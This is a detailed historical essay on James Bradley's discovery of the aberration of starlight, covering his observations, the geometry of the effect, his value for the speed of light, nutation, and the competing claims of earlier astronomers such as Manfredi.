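The first three stars fit the rule, and the others differ from it by 3″ to 5″. Bradley saw early on that some stars did not quite agree with the rule, but he could not yet tell whether the rule or his measurements were wrong. He decided to wait until he had observations from every part of the year, so that he could judge how large his errors were and whether any part of the instrument had shifted. Until then, he wrote, he "laid aside all Thoughts" about the cause, hoping to find it more easily once he knew more precisely what he had to explain.

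The delay was worthwhile because the misfits were real. The sine rule is accurate only for stars near the solstitial colure. If Bradley had kept looking for a cause in 1727, he would have been trying to explain a connection with the equinoxes and a proportion to latitude, neither of which holds for stars in general. The nutation hypothesis had failed for a similar reason, since it was devised to explain the movement of one star over part of a year.

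### The conjecture and the boat

Bradley completed his year of observations in the late summer of 1728. After comparing them and satisfying himself about the general laws of the stars' apparent motion, he returned to its cause. He had already rejected a change in the plumb line and refraction as explanations. He finally conjectured that the whole effect came from the motion of light and the Earth's yearly motion in its orbit. If light takes time to travel, a moving observer sees a star in a slightly different direction from an observer at rest, unless the motion is directly towards or away from the star. The star's apparent direction therefore changes through the year as the Earth's direction of motion changes.

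Bradley argued that because his hypothesis agreed closely with his observations, it gave at least the true law of the stars' apparent movement, whether or not readers accepted that he had found the real cause.

Bradley does not explain in the letter what made him think of light, but there is a well-known story about it. In Whewell's version, Bradley was in a boat on the Thames and noticed that the vane at the top of the mast showed a different wind direction when the boat changed course. He realized that the boat was like the Earth and the wind like the light of a star. In some versions, the sailors assured him the wind had not changed. Whewell told the story as fact. Williams (2004) repeats it with the word "apparently" in *Bradley, James*, an entry in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*.

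Fisher calls the story apocryphal. He discusses the version in Thomas Thomson's *History of the Royal Society*, published in 1812, more than eighty years after the supposed trip and fifty years after Bradley's death. Neither Fisher nor Arthur Berry, who researched Bradley's work in 1898, could find any document to support it. Bradley doesn't mention the story in his letter, but that is weak evidence against it, because he left out other things too, including how he had tested the plumb line. Still, the story has little evidence in its favour, because nobody can trace it to Bradley or to anyone who knew him.

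Bradley already knew enough to get the idea without a boat. The abandoned conjecture about the atmosphere had tied the shift to the direction of the Earth's motion. He also knew from years of work on Jupiter's moons that light has a finite speed, since their eclipses appear late when the planet is far away and the light has farther to travel. Fisher thinks this work was the source of the hypothesis. That is more plausible than the boat, but it is also an inference from what Bradley knew, because he left no account of how he got the idea.

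## Aberration defined and calculated

Aberration arises because light takes time to travel down a telescope, and during that time the Earth carries the telescope forwards. The observer has to tilt the tube slightly in the direction of the Earth's motion to keep the light on the tube's axis, so the star appears to lie where the tube points.

### The moving tube

Bradley pictured light falling vertically from a point C to a point A on a level line. An eye moving along the line is at point B when the light is at C, and both reach A at the same moment. Bradley joined B to C with a tube just wide enough for one particle of light, and let the tube travel with the eye at a constant slant. When the particle has fallen halfway to A, the tube has moved half the distance from B to A, so the particle is in the middle of the tube. The same reasoning holds for every other point of the fall. If the tube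 were vertical, the particle would hit its rear wall.

An old dictionary entry, reproduced on the website From Old Books, compares the light to falling drops. A person carrying a narrow tube through the drops must tilt it for one to fall through without touching the sides, and the right tilt depends on how fast the person is moving compared with the drops.

Timberlake derives the angle from the two speeds. If the tube is h high and light travels at speed c, the light takes a time h/c to reach the bottom. The Earth, moving at speed v, advances by vh/c in that time. For a star at right angles to the motion, the tilt θ therefore satisfies

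tan θ = (vh/c) ÷ h = v/c.

The height of the tube cancels out, so Gamma Draconis moved by the same 39″ in the 24-foot telescope at Kew and in Bradley's own telescope at Wanstead, which was about half as long. At Wanstead the light took about 13 billionths of a second to travel from the lens to the eyepiece, and in that time the Earth moved about 0.4 mm.

The Earth's average speed in its orbit is 29.8 km per second, and light travels at 299,792 km per second. The ratio is about 1 to 10,065, which gives a tilt of 20.5″. Astronomers call this angle the constant of aberration. (Relativity changes the exact formula, but by far less than Bradley could have measured.)

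If the star is not at right angles to the motion, the shift is smaller. Bradley's general rule is

sin (shift) = (v/c) × sin (angle between the star's apparent direction and the direction of motion).

Aberration shifts a star's apparent position towards the point the Earth is heading for. The shift is half its maximum for a star 30° from that point and zero for a star exactly at it. There would be no shift if light arrived instantly or the observer stood still, so Bradley's explanation needed both the finite speed of light and the motion of the Earth.

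The Earth's daily rotation also moves the observer, but Timberlake notes that this motion is about 64 times slower than the orbital motion. The rotation shifts a star's apparent position by at most 0.3″. Bradley could ignore this shift because the rotation carries an observer due east, which does not change the declination of a star crossing the meridian.

### The path a star appears to trace

The Earth's direction of motion turns through a full circle in a year, and the shift turns with it. A star at the pole of the ecliptic is always at right angles to the Earth's motion, so its shift stays at 20.5″ and it traces a circle 41″ across over the year.

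A star in the ecliptic moves back and forth along a line. Twice a year the Earth moves straight towards or away from the star, and there is no shift. Midway between those dates the Earth moves at right angles to the star's direction, and the star stands 20.5″ to one side or the other.

Any other star traces an ellipse. Its long axis is parallel to the ecliptic and measures 41″ for every star. Its short axis depends on the star's latitude, β, which is its angle from the ecliptic. When the Earth is moving toward the point of the ecliptic nearest the star, the angle between the star and the direction of motion is β, and the shift is 20.5″ × sin β. The full short axis is twice that, or 41″ × sin β.

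Bradley's telescope measured only the north–south part of this movement. For a star on the solstitial colure, the north–south line coincides with the short axis of the ellipse, so the yearly range in declination is the width of the circle at the ecliptic pole multiplied by sin β. Bradley had found this sine rule for the two Kew stars before he knew the cause. For a circle 40.4″ across, it gives 40.4″ × sin 75° = 39″ for Gamma Draconis and 40.4″ × sin 28° = 19″ for the control star, 35 Camelopardalis.

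For most stars, the ellipse lies at an angle to the north–south line. Let A be the angle at the star between the direction of the celestial pole and the direction of the ecliptic pole, and D the width of the circle at the ecliptic pole. The range in declination is then

D × √(sin² β cos² A + sin² A).

Bradley expressed the same relation through an auxiliary angle. When A is zero, the expression reduces to the sine rule. For Eta Ursae Majoris, β is 54° and A is about 39°, which gives a range of 36″, the value Bradley observed. The sine rule gives 33″.

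The theory also explains the dates of Gamma Draconis's shifts. The star shifts south in March, when the Earth is heading for the most southerly point of the ecliptic, and north in September, when the Earth is heading for the most northerly. In December and June the Earth's motion shifts the star sideways, which Bradley did not detect because he was measuring declination.

His six o'clock rule follows in a similar way. Seen from London, the point the Earth is heading for crosses the meridian at about six in the morning, always south of the zenith, so a star overhead at that time shifts due south. At six in the evening the opposite point is south of the zenith, and a star overhead shifts north, away from it.

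Bradley simplified his calculation by treating the Earth's orbit as a circle, and correctly judged that this would not noticeably affect his results. The Earth's speed varies by slightly less than 2 per cent on either side of its average, which changes the shift by about a third of an arcsecond.

### How aberration differs from parallax

Parallax would also make a star trace a circle, an ellipse or a line, depending on its latitude. The two effects differ in the following ways.

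| | Annual parallax | Aberration |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Change in the Earth's position | Change in the Earth's velocity |
| Direction of the shift | Towards the Sun's side of the sky | Towards the point the Earth is heading for |
| Half the long axis of the ellipse | 206,265″ ÷ distance in Earth–Sun distances | 20.5″ for every star |
| Gamma Draconis farthest south | December | March |
| Gamma Draconis farthest north | June | September |

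Aberration shifts a star in any given direction three months after parallax does. The Earth's orbit is nearly circular, so the Earth always moves nearly at right angles to the line between it and the Sun, and its direction of motion takes three months to turn through a right angle.

Aberration also shifts a star's apparent position much more than parallax does, even for nearby stars. The German astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel first measured a star's parallax in 1838, finding 0.314″ for 61 Cygni. Explaining Science (2019) points out that this is about 65 times smaller than the shift from aberration. Timberlake concludes that nobody could have measured parallax by Hooke's method without first knowing about aberration.

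Because aberration does not depend on distance, two stars that look close together shift together, even if one is much farther away. The close pairs that Bradley and Pound watched in 1718 and 1719 therefore could not have revealed aberration. For the same reason, such pairs were useful for measuring parallax, and Bessel and others succeeded with them in the 1830s.

### The speed of light from Gamma Draconis

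Bradley calculated the speed of light from the movement of Gamma Draconis, which had shifted 39″ in declination between March and September. A star at the ecliptic pole would have moved 39″ ÷ sin 75°, or 40.4″. Half of that, 20.2″, is the constant of aberration on this measurement. The tangent of 20.2″ is about 1/10,210, so light travels about 10,210 times as fast as the Earth.

Bradley could then calculate how long light takes to arrive from the Sun without knowing the Sun's distance. The length of the Earth's orbit is 2π times the Earth–Sun distance, and the Earth covers it in 365¼ days, so it travels one Earth–Sun distance in 365¼ ÷ 2π, or about 58.1 days. Light, which by Bradley's ratio is 10,210 times faster, takes 8 minutes 12 seconds. With the modern value for the Earth's speed, the same ratio gives a speed of light of about 304,000 km per second, 1.4 per cent too high.

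Astronomers had already used the eclipses of Jupiter's moons to estimate how long light takes to travel from the Sun to the Earth. In 1676 the Danish astronomer Ole Rømer had attributed irregularities in their timing to the time light takes to cross the Earth's orbit. Bradley gave Rømer's figure for the Sun-to-Earth journey as about 11 minutes, and wrote that others had since reduced it to about 7. He called his own result "as it were a Mean" between the two.

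The agreement was loose, because the earlier figures differed by more than half of the smaller one. It was still a real test, because the eclipse timings were independent of the observations at Kew and Wanstead. A light time of 7 minutes implies a constant of aberration of about 17″, and 11 minutes implies about 27″. Anyone who accepted the timings and the Earth's orbit could have predicted roughly this range before observing any star. The observed value of 20.2″ fell within it.

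Bradley also concluded that reflection does not change the speed of light. The aberration method used the stars' own light, while the eclipse method used sunlight reflected by Jupiter's moons, and the two seemed to give the same speed. Given the spread in the eclipse timings, this was at best a rough check.

### Eight stars and one speed

Bradley then repeated the calculation for seven other stars, using the movement he had observed in each to work out how wide a circle a star at the ecliptic pole would trace. The last column of the table shows how far each star should have moved, calculated from a circle 40.5″ across and the stars' positions in 1730.

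| Star | Dates compared | Movement observed | Width of circle implied | Movement expected from a 40.5″ circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma Draconis | March and September | 39″ | 40.4″ | 39.1″ |
| Beta Draconis | March and September | 39″ | 40.2″ | 39.3″ |
| Eta Ursae Majoris | January and July | 36″ | 40.4″ | 36.1″ |
| Alpha Cassiopeiae | December and June | 34″ | 40.8″ | 33.5″ |
| Tau Persei | Late December and 29 July | 25″ | 41″ | 24.6″ |
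| Alpha Persei | January and July | 23″ | 40.2″ | 23.2″ |
| 35 Camelopardalis | March and September | 19″ | 40.2″ | 19.1″ |
| Capella | February and August | About 16″ | About 40″ | 16.3″ |

The observed movements agree with the expected ones to within about half an arcsecond. The sine rule had been off by 3″ to 5″ for three of these stars. The figure for Tau Persei covers only part of its yearly range, because the star was too faint to see in late June, when it should have been farthest south. Bradley trusted Capella least. It passed farther from his zenith than the others and showed some small changes that aberration did not explain.

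The stars ranged in brightness from Capella, of the first magnitude, to stars of the fifth or sixth, and Bradley thought it very likely that their distances also differed greatly. Yet the implied circles all measured between 40″ and 41″. He concluded that the light of all stars travels at the same speed, whatever their distance. If parallax had caused the movement, its size would have varied with each star's distance.

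Bradley used these and several other stars to settle on a circle 40½″ wide and a time of 8 minutes 13 seconds for light to travel from the Sun to Earth. He thought the width was correct to within 1″ and the time to within five or ten seconds. The modern figures are 41.0″ and 8 minutes 19 seconds, both within his margins.

In *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years*, Høg (2017) puts the accuracy of Bradley's constant of aberration at 1″. The constant is half the width of the circle, so Bradley's value was 20.25″. His actual error was only about a quarter of an arcsecond. By comparison, Høg gives errors of about one arcminute for the best star positions measured in Tycho's time.

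### The movement through the year

The comparison of yearly ranges uses only two dates for each star. Bradley also checked whether the stars followed the predicted curve between those dates. The table gives part of his record for Gamma Draconis, measured southwards from its northern limit in September 1727. The predicted amounts follow from a range of 39″ and the Sun's position on each date.

| Date | South of its September 1727 place, observed | Predicted by aberration |
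|---|---|---|
| 20 October 1727 | 4½″ | 4½″ |
| 17 November | 11½″ | 12″ |
| 6 December | 17½″ | 18½″ |
| 24 January 1728 | 34″ | 34″ |
| 10 February | 38″ | 37″ |
| 7 March | 39″ | 39″ |
| 6 April | 36″ | 36½″ |
| 6 May | 28½″ | 29½″ |
| 5 June | 18½″ | 20″ |
| 3 July | 11½″ | 11½″ |
| 2 August | 4″ | 4″ |
| 6 September | 0″ | 0″ |

The largest difference between observation and prediction for Gamma Draconis is 1½″. But this star was a weak test of the theory on its own, because the equinox-based rule Bradley had formed at Kew fitted it just as well. Eta Ursae Majoris was a better test because it had not followed the old rule. Bradley observed it about 50 times in a year, and all but one of the results came within 2″ of the prediction. He had already marked the exception as doubtful because the air was unsteady.

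Bradley chose which observations to print, but Rigaud's edition of his papers later allowed others to check the rest. The Königsberg astronomer Busch recalculated the whole series in *Reduction of the Observations Made by Bradley at Kew and Wansted* (1838). He called it extremely accurate and judged that even in his own day nobody could make a series better suited to the purpose. He suggested only one improvement, a reversible telescope, which would have revealed any slow change in its alignment.

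### The limit on parallax

After accounting for aberration, Bradley could look again for parallax in the remaining motion. Gamma Draconis was a good star for this because aberration puts it at nearly the same declination in early December and early June, when parallax should put it at opposite extremes.

Bradley found that the star fitted the aberration curve almost equally well in December and June. On 6 December it was 1″ north of its predicted place, and on 5 June it was 1½″ north. Parallax would have shifted it in opposite directions on the two dates. The half-arcsecond difference is in the direction of parallax but much smaller than the error of a single observation.

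Bradley wrote that the parallaxes of Gamma Draconis and Eta Ursae Majoris were certainly below 2″, and that he would probably have noticed a parallax of 1″. He inferred that Gamma Draconis was more than 400,000 times as far away as the Sun.

The modern definition of parallax uses half the yearly swing, so a parallax of 1″ corresponds to 206,265 Earth–Sun distances. Bradley's figure for the distance is about twice as large, so his 1″ must be the angle across the whole width of the Earth's orbit, which makes his limit 0.5″ in modern terms. Timberlake reads it this way, but MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, compares Bradley's 1″ directly with modern parallaxes, which makes his limit look twice as large as it was.

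Bradley's single observations were sometimes 2″ off, but he had more than 70 of Gamma Draconis. If their typical error was about 1″, a yearly swing fitted to all of them would be uncertain by only about 0.2″ on either side of the mean, so a parallax of 0.5″ would have been detectable. This assumes that the errors were independent of the season. Bradley could not fully guarantee that, since a yearly change in the instrument could have hidden a parallax of that size.

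The modern value for the star's parallax is 0.021″, although MacTutor gives 0.017″. At 0.021″ the star is nearly ten million Earth–Sun distances away, about 24 times farther than Bradley's minimum. His limit was therefore correct, and it ruled out the 30″ swing that Hooke had claimed. Bradley concluded that stellar parallaxes were much smaller than earlier observers had supposed.

### The residuals and the true nutation

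To isolate the yearly movement, Bradley had to subtract precession, which moves the equinoxes by about 50″ a year along the ecliptic. Stars near the equinoctial colure, the circle through the celestial poles and the equinoxes, had changed their declinations by 1½″ or 2″ a year more than this rate would produce, while some stars near the solstitial colure had changed by less.

Bradley mentioned both discrepancies in his letter to Halley, but could not say whether they had a regular cause or came from the instrument. To keep them from distorting his result, he subtracted the yearly change he had observed in each star, whatever its cause. He noted that the result would have been nearly the same without this adjustment.

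Nearly twenty years later, Bradley explained in *James Bradley's 1747 letter read to the Royal Society* that the Earth's axis does nod, but over more than eighteen years instead of one. The Society heard the letter on 14 February 1748 by modern reckoning, which was still 1747 in the English legal year.

Bradley first tested the instrument. The wire of his plumb line had broken three or four times in the first year, so he wondered whether the replacements had caused the discrepancies. He lined up a mark on the arc with one wire, hung another in its place and compared the two. After several trials, the settings agreed to within half an arcsecond.

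By 1732 the discrepancies had grown to 9″ or 10″, too large to blame on the instrument, and Bradley began to suspect that the Moon caused them. In Newton's theory, precession occurs because the Sun and Moon pull on the bulge around the Earth's equator. The Moon's orbit is tilted to the ecliptic, and its nodes, the points where it crosses the ecliptic, complete a circuit in 18.6 years. As they move, the angle between the Moon's orbit and the Earth's equator changes by more than ten degrees, so the Moon's pull on the bulge should vary too. In 1727 the angle was at its greatest, and the precession Bradley observed was faster than average.

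However, a varying rate of precession could not explain the motions of stars near the solstitial colure. Bradley therefore compared Gamma Draconis with the control star again, as he had when he ruled out a yearly nutation. This time the control star had moved about as far south as Gamma Draconis had moved north, as expected if the Earth's axis was nodding. Other pairs of stars on opposite sides of the celestial pole behaved the same way.

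Between 1727 and 1736, precession should have carried Gamma Draconis about 8″ south. Instead the star moved 10″ north, a difference of 18″. Bradley saw that this might also mean that the Earth's axis was steadily becoming less tilted to the ecliptic. But a change of 18″ in nine years would amount to an arcminute in thirty, far more than older observations allowed. To settle the question, he had to observe through a complete cycle of the Moon's nodes. By 1747 the stars had returned to where they would have been if the tilt of the axis had not changed.

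John Machin, secretary of the Royal Society, calculated how the pole should move if the Moon were responsible, and his figures rose and fell with Bradley's observations. Bradley represented the nutation as a motion of the pole around a small circle with a radius of 9″, completed once every eighteen years and seven months. Later theory replaced the circle with an ellipse. Busch's 1838 formula corresponds to an ellipse with semi-axes of about 9.0″ and 6.7″.

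Bradley could discover aberration and nutation separately because their periods differ. Whewell explained that aberration appears when an astronomer compares observations from different seasons, and nutation when he compares different years. By Bradley's later figures, nutation moved Gamma Draconis by less than 1″ between September 1727 and September 1728, the year in which he traced its 39″ aberration.

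Bradley eventually made more than 300 observations of Gamma Draconis at Wanstead. Aberration and nutation together could change its declination by as much as 56½″. After he corrected for both and for precession, only eleven observations differed from the star's average place by as much as 2″, and none by as much as 3″.

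## Astronomers who recorded the shift without explaining it

Aberration shifts every star by up to 20.5″, so any astronomer who measured star positions precisely enough in different seasons would have recorded it. Several did so in the half-century before Bradley wrote to Halley, while they too were looking for parallax. The two effects peak three months apart, so the dates of an old record are the best way to tell which one it contains.

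The table shows when each effect should have reached its extreme values in the quantities these astronomers measured. The dates follow the modern calendar and are calculated from the stars' positions around 1700.

| Quantity | Extremes from parallax | Extremes from aberration | Yearly range from aberration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole Star's distance from the celestial pole | Late March and late September | Late June and late December | 41″ |
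| Declination of Sirius | Late June and late December | Late March and late September | 26″ |
| Time between the meridian crossings of Sirius and Vega | Late March and late September | Late June and late December | 6.3 seconds |
| Time between the meridian crossings of Sirius and Arcturus | Between late January and late March, and six months later | Late May and late November | 4.7 seconds |

### The Pole Star

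Jean Picard noted in 1671 that the height of the Pole Star changed with the seasons, according to *The contribution of Eustachio Manfredi to studies on aberration of light*, published by the Museo della Specola in Bologna. Picard travelled from Paris to the ruins of Tycho's observatory in Denmark that year. Galileo Unbound's *The Aberration of Starlight* describes the full yearly shift of about 40″ as only a bit larger than the accuracy of measurements at the time. With only one star and a shift so close to the size of his errors, Picard could hardly work out a law for the change.

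Flamsteed had better instruments and more time. He observed the Pole Star from 1689 to 1697, found a yearly change of about 40″, and took it for parallax. Aberration should have produced a change of almost exactly that size. John Wallis had been pressing him to publish, and in 1699 printed Flamsteed's letter describing the result.

Jacques Cassini accepted Flamsteed's measurements but not his explanation. He showed that Flamsteed had neglected the tilt of the Earth's equator to the ecliptic. Parallax shifts a star towards the Sun. In June the Sun stood on the same side of the ecliptic pole as the Pole Star, so parallax would have put the star closest to the ecliptic in June and farthest from it in December. But Flamsteed had measured the star's distance from the celestial pole, which the tilt separates from the ecliptic pole. Seen from the celestial pole, the star lay in nearly the same direction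 as the Sun in March, so parallax would have put it farthest from that pole in March and nearest in September.

Flamsteed did not concede the point. According to the Royal Society's catalogue, he wrote to Christopher Wren in 1702 that Cassini had misunderstood him, though the catalogue names Cassini's father as the critic. Unlike Flamsteed, Cassini had a correct prediction for parallax, which gave him good evidence that the Pole Star's yearly motion had some other cause. Molyneux and Bradley encountered the same problem at Kew a quarter of a century later.

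Cassini nevertheless resumed his search for parallax. In 1714 and 1715 he observed Sirius through a telescope fixed in the meridian and found small seasonal changes, which he interpreted as a parallactic shift of 8″ to each side. This agreed closely with a figure from the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens, which must have made it seem more reliable. The true parallax of Sirius is less than half an arcsecond.

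Cassini probably had not measured aberration either, because his results could be reconciled with the dates expected for parallax. Atmospheric refraction is a more likely source of error. Sirius crosses the meridian of Paris only about 25° above the horizon, where refraction raises its apparent position by about two arcminutes. A change of a few per cent in that refraction between summer and winter would shift the star by several arcseconds. Cassini knew what parallax should look like, but he had chosen a star whose position he could not measure accurately enough.

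### A Copernican triumph in Copenhagen

Ole Rømer, who was the first to estimate how long light takes to cross the Earth's orbit, also looked for parallax by timing stars as they crossed the meridian. The sky appears to turn through 15″ every second, so the time between two stars' crossings gives the difference in their right ascensions. If parallax or aberration shifts either star east or west, the interval changes.

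After Rømer died in 1710, his former assistant Peder Horrebow analysed his observations and announced in 1727, in his book *Copernicus Triumphans*, that they contained a parallax. Gualandi and Bònoli, in *Eustachio Manfredi e la prima conferma osservativa della teoria dell'aberrazione annua*, give his result as 2″ for both Sirius and Vega. A fire in Copenhagen destroyed nearly all of Rømer's papers in 1728, so later astronomers had few original records to check Horrebow's analysis against.

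Nielsen's *Horrebow, Peder Nielsen* reports that the astronomer C. A. F. Peters disproved the result in 1848 by tracing it to the running of the clocks. The choice of stars made this kind of error especially easy to mistake for parallax. Sirius and Vega cross the meridian nearly twelve hours apart, so the interval from Sirius to Vega falls at night in March and in the daytime in September. A parallax of 2″ in both stars would change the interval by about 0.6 seconds between those months. A clock that gained 0.3 seconds during the night and lost it again during the day would produce the same change.

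Horrebow therefore probably does not belong among the astronomers who recorded aberration. He might have found it in Rømer's observations if he had compared June with December, because aberration should have changed the interval by more than six seconds between those months. But anyone looking for parallax in these two stars would concentrate on March and September, and aberration had little effect on that comparison.

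### Manfredi's test for parallax

Eustachio Manfredi (1674–1739), who lectured in mathematics at the University of Bologna, came closer than any of them. In 1707 Giacomo Filippo Maraldi sent him timings of Sirius and Arcturus that the Paris astronomers had made in 1704 and 1705. Manfredi at once began a similar series in Bologna, at the private observatory of Count Luigi Ferdinando Marsili, but it closed before he had enough measurements to confirm the changes recorded in Paris. Its public successor did not receive its main instruments until 1727, according to the Biographical Encyclopedia of Astronomers' *Manfredi, Eustachio* (2007).

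During the interruption Manfredi worked on the theory of parallax. Nobody had yet published its geometry in detail, and without that an observer could make Flamsteed's mistake. Manfredi assumed that the Earth circles the Sun and worked out the ellipse that a star at any given latitude should trace, and where on the ellipse it should be at each time of year. To test a set of timings, he converted them from seconds of time to arcseconds, represented them as line segments and projected these onto the ellipses he had drawn. He set out this geometry in a 1722 pamphlet, which became the first part of his book *De annuis inerrantium stellarum aberrationibus* ("On the yearly aberrations of the fixed stars").

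In 1727 and 1728 he returned to Sirius and Arcturus, both bright enough to observe by day. He used a semicircular instrument about three metres across, mounted on a wall in the meridian. The new timings agreed very closely with those from Paris more than twenty years earlier, so a fault in either observatory's instruments was an unlikely explanation.

Manfredi then compared the available observations with his geometry. Parallax could account for Hooke's observations of Gamma Draconis and Cassini's of Sirius, but not for Flamsteed's of the Pole Star or for the timings of Sirius and Arcturus. (Hooke's observations agreed with parallax only because of his errors. Aberration should have moved his star about 7″ north between his first and last observations, but he reported a movement of more than 20″ south.) Whatever the distances of Sirius and Arcturus, parallax would have made the interval between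 them longest at some date from late January to late March, whereas aberration makes it longest in late May.

Manfredi concluded that astronomers had to look for another cause, but he did not name one. Gualandi and Bònoli credit him with introducing the word "aberration". He used it for yearly displacements in general, including those that parallax might explain. Bradley later adopted it for the effect he had discovered.

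### The censor

Manfredi finished the manuscript in March 1729, a month after Bradley's letter came out in London. Bologna was part of the Papal States, and the Church did not allow books teaching the Earth's motion to circulate freely until 1757. The manuscript went to Rome for review. Antonio Leprotti, the pope's physician and a close friend of Manfredi, tried to speed up the review and passed on the changes the censors wanted.

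On 2 April Leprotti reported a suspicion that the book gave too much attention to the Earth's motion. A week later he complained about their bad luck with the reviser. In May he wrote of the concern that the book might give the Copernicans arguments to prove their system. It received its licence on 30 May.

The censors asked Manfredi to declare himself openly against Copernicus, but they seem to have accepted much less. The Museo della Specola concludes from the manuscript that the only change was probably the added words *Copernici sectatores*, "followers of Copernicus". This let Manfredi attribute the idea of a moving Earth to other people while still using it in his calculations.

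Censorship is a poor explanation of why Manfredi failed to find the cause of aberration. He had used a moving Earth in his geometry since at least 1722, if only as a hypothesis, but he did not combine the Earth's velocity with the speed of light. Linda Hall Library's *Eustachio Manfredi* (2019) suggests that aberration was very hard to explain in Italy, where official doctrine held that the Earth did not move. Fear of the censors may have discouraged him from trying, but these historians cite no surviving letter showing that he had the idea and suppressed it.

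Manfredi had less to work with than Gualandi and Bònoli suggest when they write that he had long had everything Bradley had, perhaps in more accurate form. Each of his intervals mixed the shifts of two stars, and until late 1728 he worked almost entirely with one pair. Bradley found his six o'clock rule, which a single pair could not have revealed, by measuring the north–south movement of many stars separately.

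### Confirmation in right ascension

In October 1728 Manfredi extended his programme to 14 stars. The Museo della Specola suspects that he had already heard of Bradley's discovery. He had certainly known of Molyneux's project since late 1726, from a letter by the English clergyman William Derham. But Bradley had only just completed his year of observations and did not announce his explanation until January 1729. Manfredi also had reason enough to observe more stars without knowing of the discovery, because parallax had failed to explain the shifts of Sirius and Arcturus.

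Manfredi first learned details of Bradley's theory from a letter printed in a French-language journal in 1729, which Leprotti copied for him. A translation of Bradley's own letter reached Bologna in September, when the new series of measurements was almost complete. Manfredi had therefore made most of them before he had the full theory, and could not have adjusted them to agree with it.

Bradley had measured only declination. His explanation also predicts an east–west shift, which changes a star's right ascension. In modern notation, the shift is

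change in right ascension = −k × (sin α sin L + cos α cos L cos 23.5°) ÷ cos δ,

where k is the constant of aberration, α and δ are the star's right ascension and declination, and L is the Sun's distance along the ecliptic from the March equinox. Dividing the result by 15 converts arcseconds to seconds of time. Sirius and Arcturus each swing by about 1.4 seconds on either side of their average places. They are partly out of step, so the interval between them changes by 4.7 seconds over the year.

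Manfredi could time a crossing to about half a second, or 7.5″ in right ascension, which was less precise than Bradley's measurements but enough to detect a change of several seconds. The test was also demanding, because Bradley's declinations had already fixed the aberration constant, k, and left nothing to adjust.

The two men's measurements were also vulnerable to different errors. Air bends the light of a star on the meridian vertically, which changes its measured declination but not its crossing time. A clock error changes the measured crossing time but doesn't affect a declination measured with a plumb line. Even the daily clock error that misled Horrebow would not have added to the shift caused by aberration, since the error follows roughly the same dates as parallax.

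Manfredi found that his observations fitted Bradley's law. He finished his study, *De novissimis circa fixorum siderum errores observationibus*, in October 1730, and the Bologna Institute of Sciences printed it in 1731. It remained the only published confirmation for years. Gualandi and Bònoli say that it rested on far more data than Bradley had, and count 91 pairs of stars. Fourteen stars form 91 pairs, so Manfredi evidently compared every star with every other. But once he knew how far one star was from each of the other 13, he could calculate the remaining differences, so only 13 of the comparisons were independent. The value of his work therefore lay more in the new coordinate than in the quantity of data.

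### Prudence or conviction

Manfredi accepted Bradley's law but did not endorse the moving Earth behind it. Leprotti had advised him not to support the idea too openly and, if possible, to refute it. Manfredi ended the study with an attempted refutation that Gualandi and Bònoli (2009), in *The search for stellar parallax and the discovery of the aberration*, call decidedly contorted. They write that he judged Bradley's hypothesis rash, "or was 'supposed' to".

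The best evidence that Manfredi was being prudent comes from private letters. On 25 October 1730 he wrote to Leprotti that he had treated the Earth's motion as a hypothesis only because the censors required it. Leprotti replied in November that the study's long criticism of Horrebow would greatly help to lift suspicion. The criticism was scientifically sound, and it also showed a papal censor that Manfredi could reject a supposed proof of Copernicus.

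Others take his reserve as sincere. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Manfredi, Eustachio* (2008) says that he considered Bradley's explanation insufficiently tested and believed all his life that the Earth was stationary. His university lectures, published in 1749 after his death, lend some support to the first claim. He taught that perfect certainty exists only in pure geometry, and that astronomers should know the effects thoroughly before they speculate about causes. His example of the harm premature theories could do was Descartes's theory that whirlpools of matter carry the planets.

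But the same lectures count against the second claim, that Manfredi was firmly convinced the Earth stood still. He told his students that Newton's system, which requires the Earth to move round the Sun, agreed wonderfully with the facts and was the only one with a chance of being correct. He would hardly have written this if he was sure the Earth didn't move, especially in the Papal States, where it could bring him no advantage.

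Gualandi and Bònoli think that prudence and conviction could coexist and reinforce each other, which seems right for causes in general. Even Bradley, who had no censor to fear, offered his law as true whether or not readers accepted his explanation. On the Earth's motion in particular, the letter to Leprotti deserves more weight than the lectures, because Manfredi wrote it to a friend and gave his reason directly. The letter makes prudence the better explanation of what he printed, but it does not establish how confident he was that the Earth moved.

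### The claim of priority

Some accounts say that Manfredi discovered aberration in 1719, ten years before Bradley. The *Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography* gives that date but says only that he had "apparently" concluded by then that the stars' movements were not parallax. MacTutor's *Eustachio Manfredi* omits the "apparently" and attributes a ten-year delay in publication to the censors in Rome.

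The chronology does not support such a delay. Manfredi finished the manuscript in March 1729 and received his licence within about two months. The book used observations from 1727 and 1728, so he could not have submitted it in that form ten years earlier. In 1719 he had no working observatory, and the Bologna timings he had made before the interruption were too few to settle the question. He may well have suspected that parallax did not fit the Paris timings, but neither account cites any document from 1719 as evidence.

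Even if the 1719 date is right, Manfredi had reached only a negative conclusion by then. Cassini had reached the same conclusion about the Pole Star by 1699, so a definition of discovery that credits Manfredi would credit Cassini first. If recording the movement is enough, Picard came before both. None of the three could have predicted how far a star would move or in which month it would turn back.

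An earlier printing of Manfredi's *De annuis* would have established only that several reported movements of stars were not parallax and that their cause was unknown, although Museo Galileo's *Eustachio Manfredi* suggests that he lost the discovery by publishing a few months too late. Molyneux and Bradley had known both things about Gamma Draconis since the winter of 1725–26. Bradley's claim to the discovery rests on the law he added by the end of 1728, which gave the size and timing of the movement for any star, including stars he had never observed. Manfredi was the first to show that the law also held in a direction Bradley had not measured.

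## Does aberration show that the Earth moves?

Bradley did not claim in print to have proved that the Earth moves. At the end of his letter to Halley, he conceded that "the Anti-Copernicans have still room" to object, because he had found no parallax. They could also reject his explanation of aberration, he wrote, by denying that light takes time to travel as well as denying that the Earth moves. He called these two claims postulates and expected most astronomers and philosophers of his day to grant both. In the printed letter, he therefore assumed that the Earth moves and derived the shift of the stars from its motion. In a third version, which he never published, he went further and challenged his opponents to explain the shift with the Earth at rest.

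That challenge turns Bradley's explanation into an argument for the Earth's motion. The argument has four premises:

1. Every star tested follows one yearly law with one constant, whatever its brightness.
2. Light takes time to travel.
3. If light takes time and the Earth orbits the Sun, the stars must shift by an amount that astronomers can work out from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons.
4. No geostatic account yields this shift without adjustments made for the purpose.

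This argument is not a strict proof, because a critic could grant all four premises and still hold that the Earth is at rest. But the critic would have to treat the agreement as a coincidence, while the Earth's motion explains it.

### One law for every star

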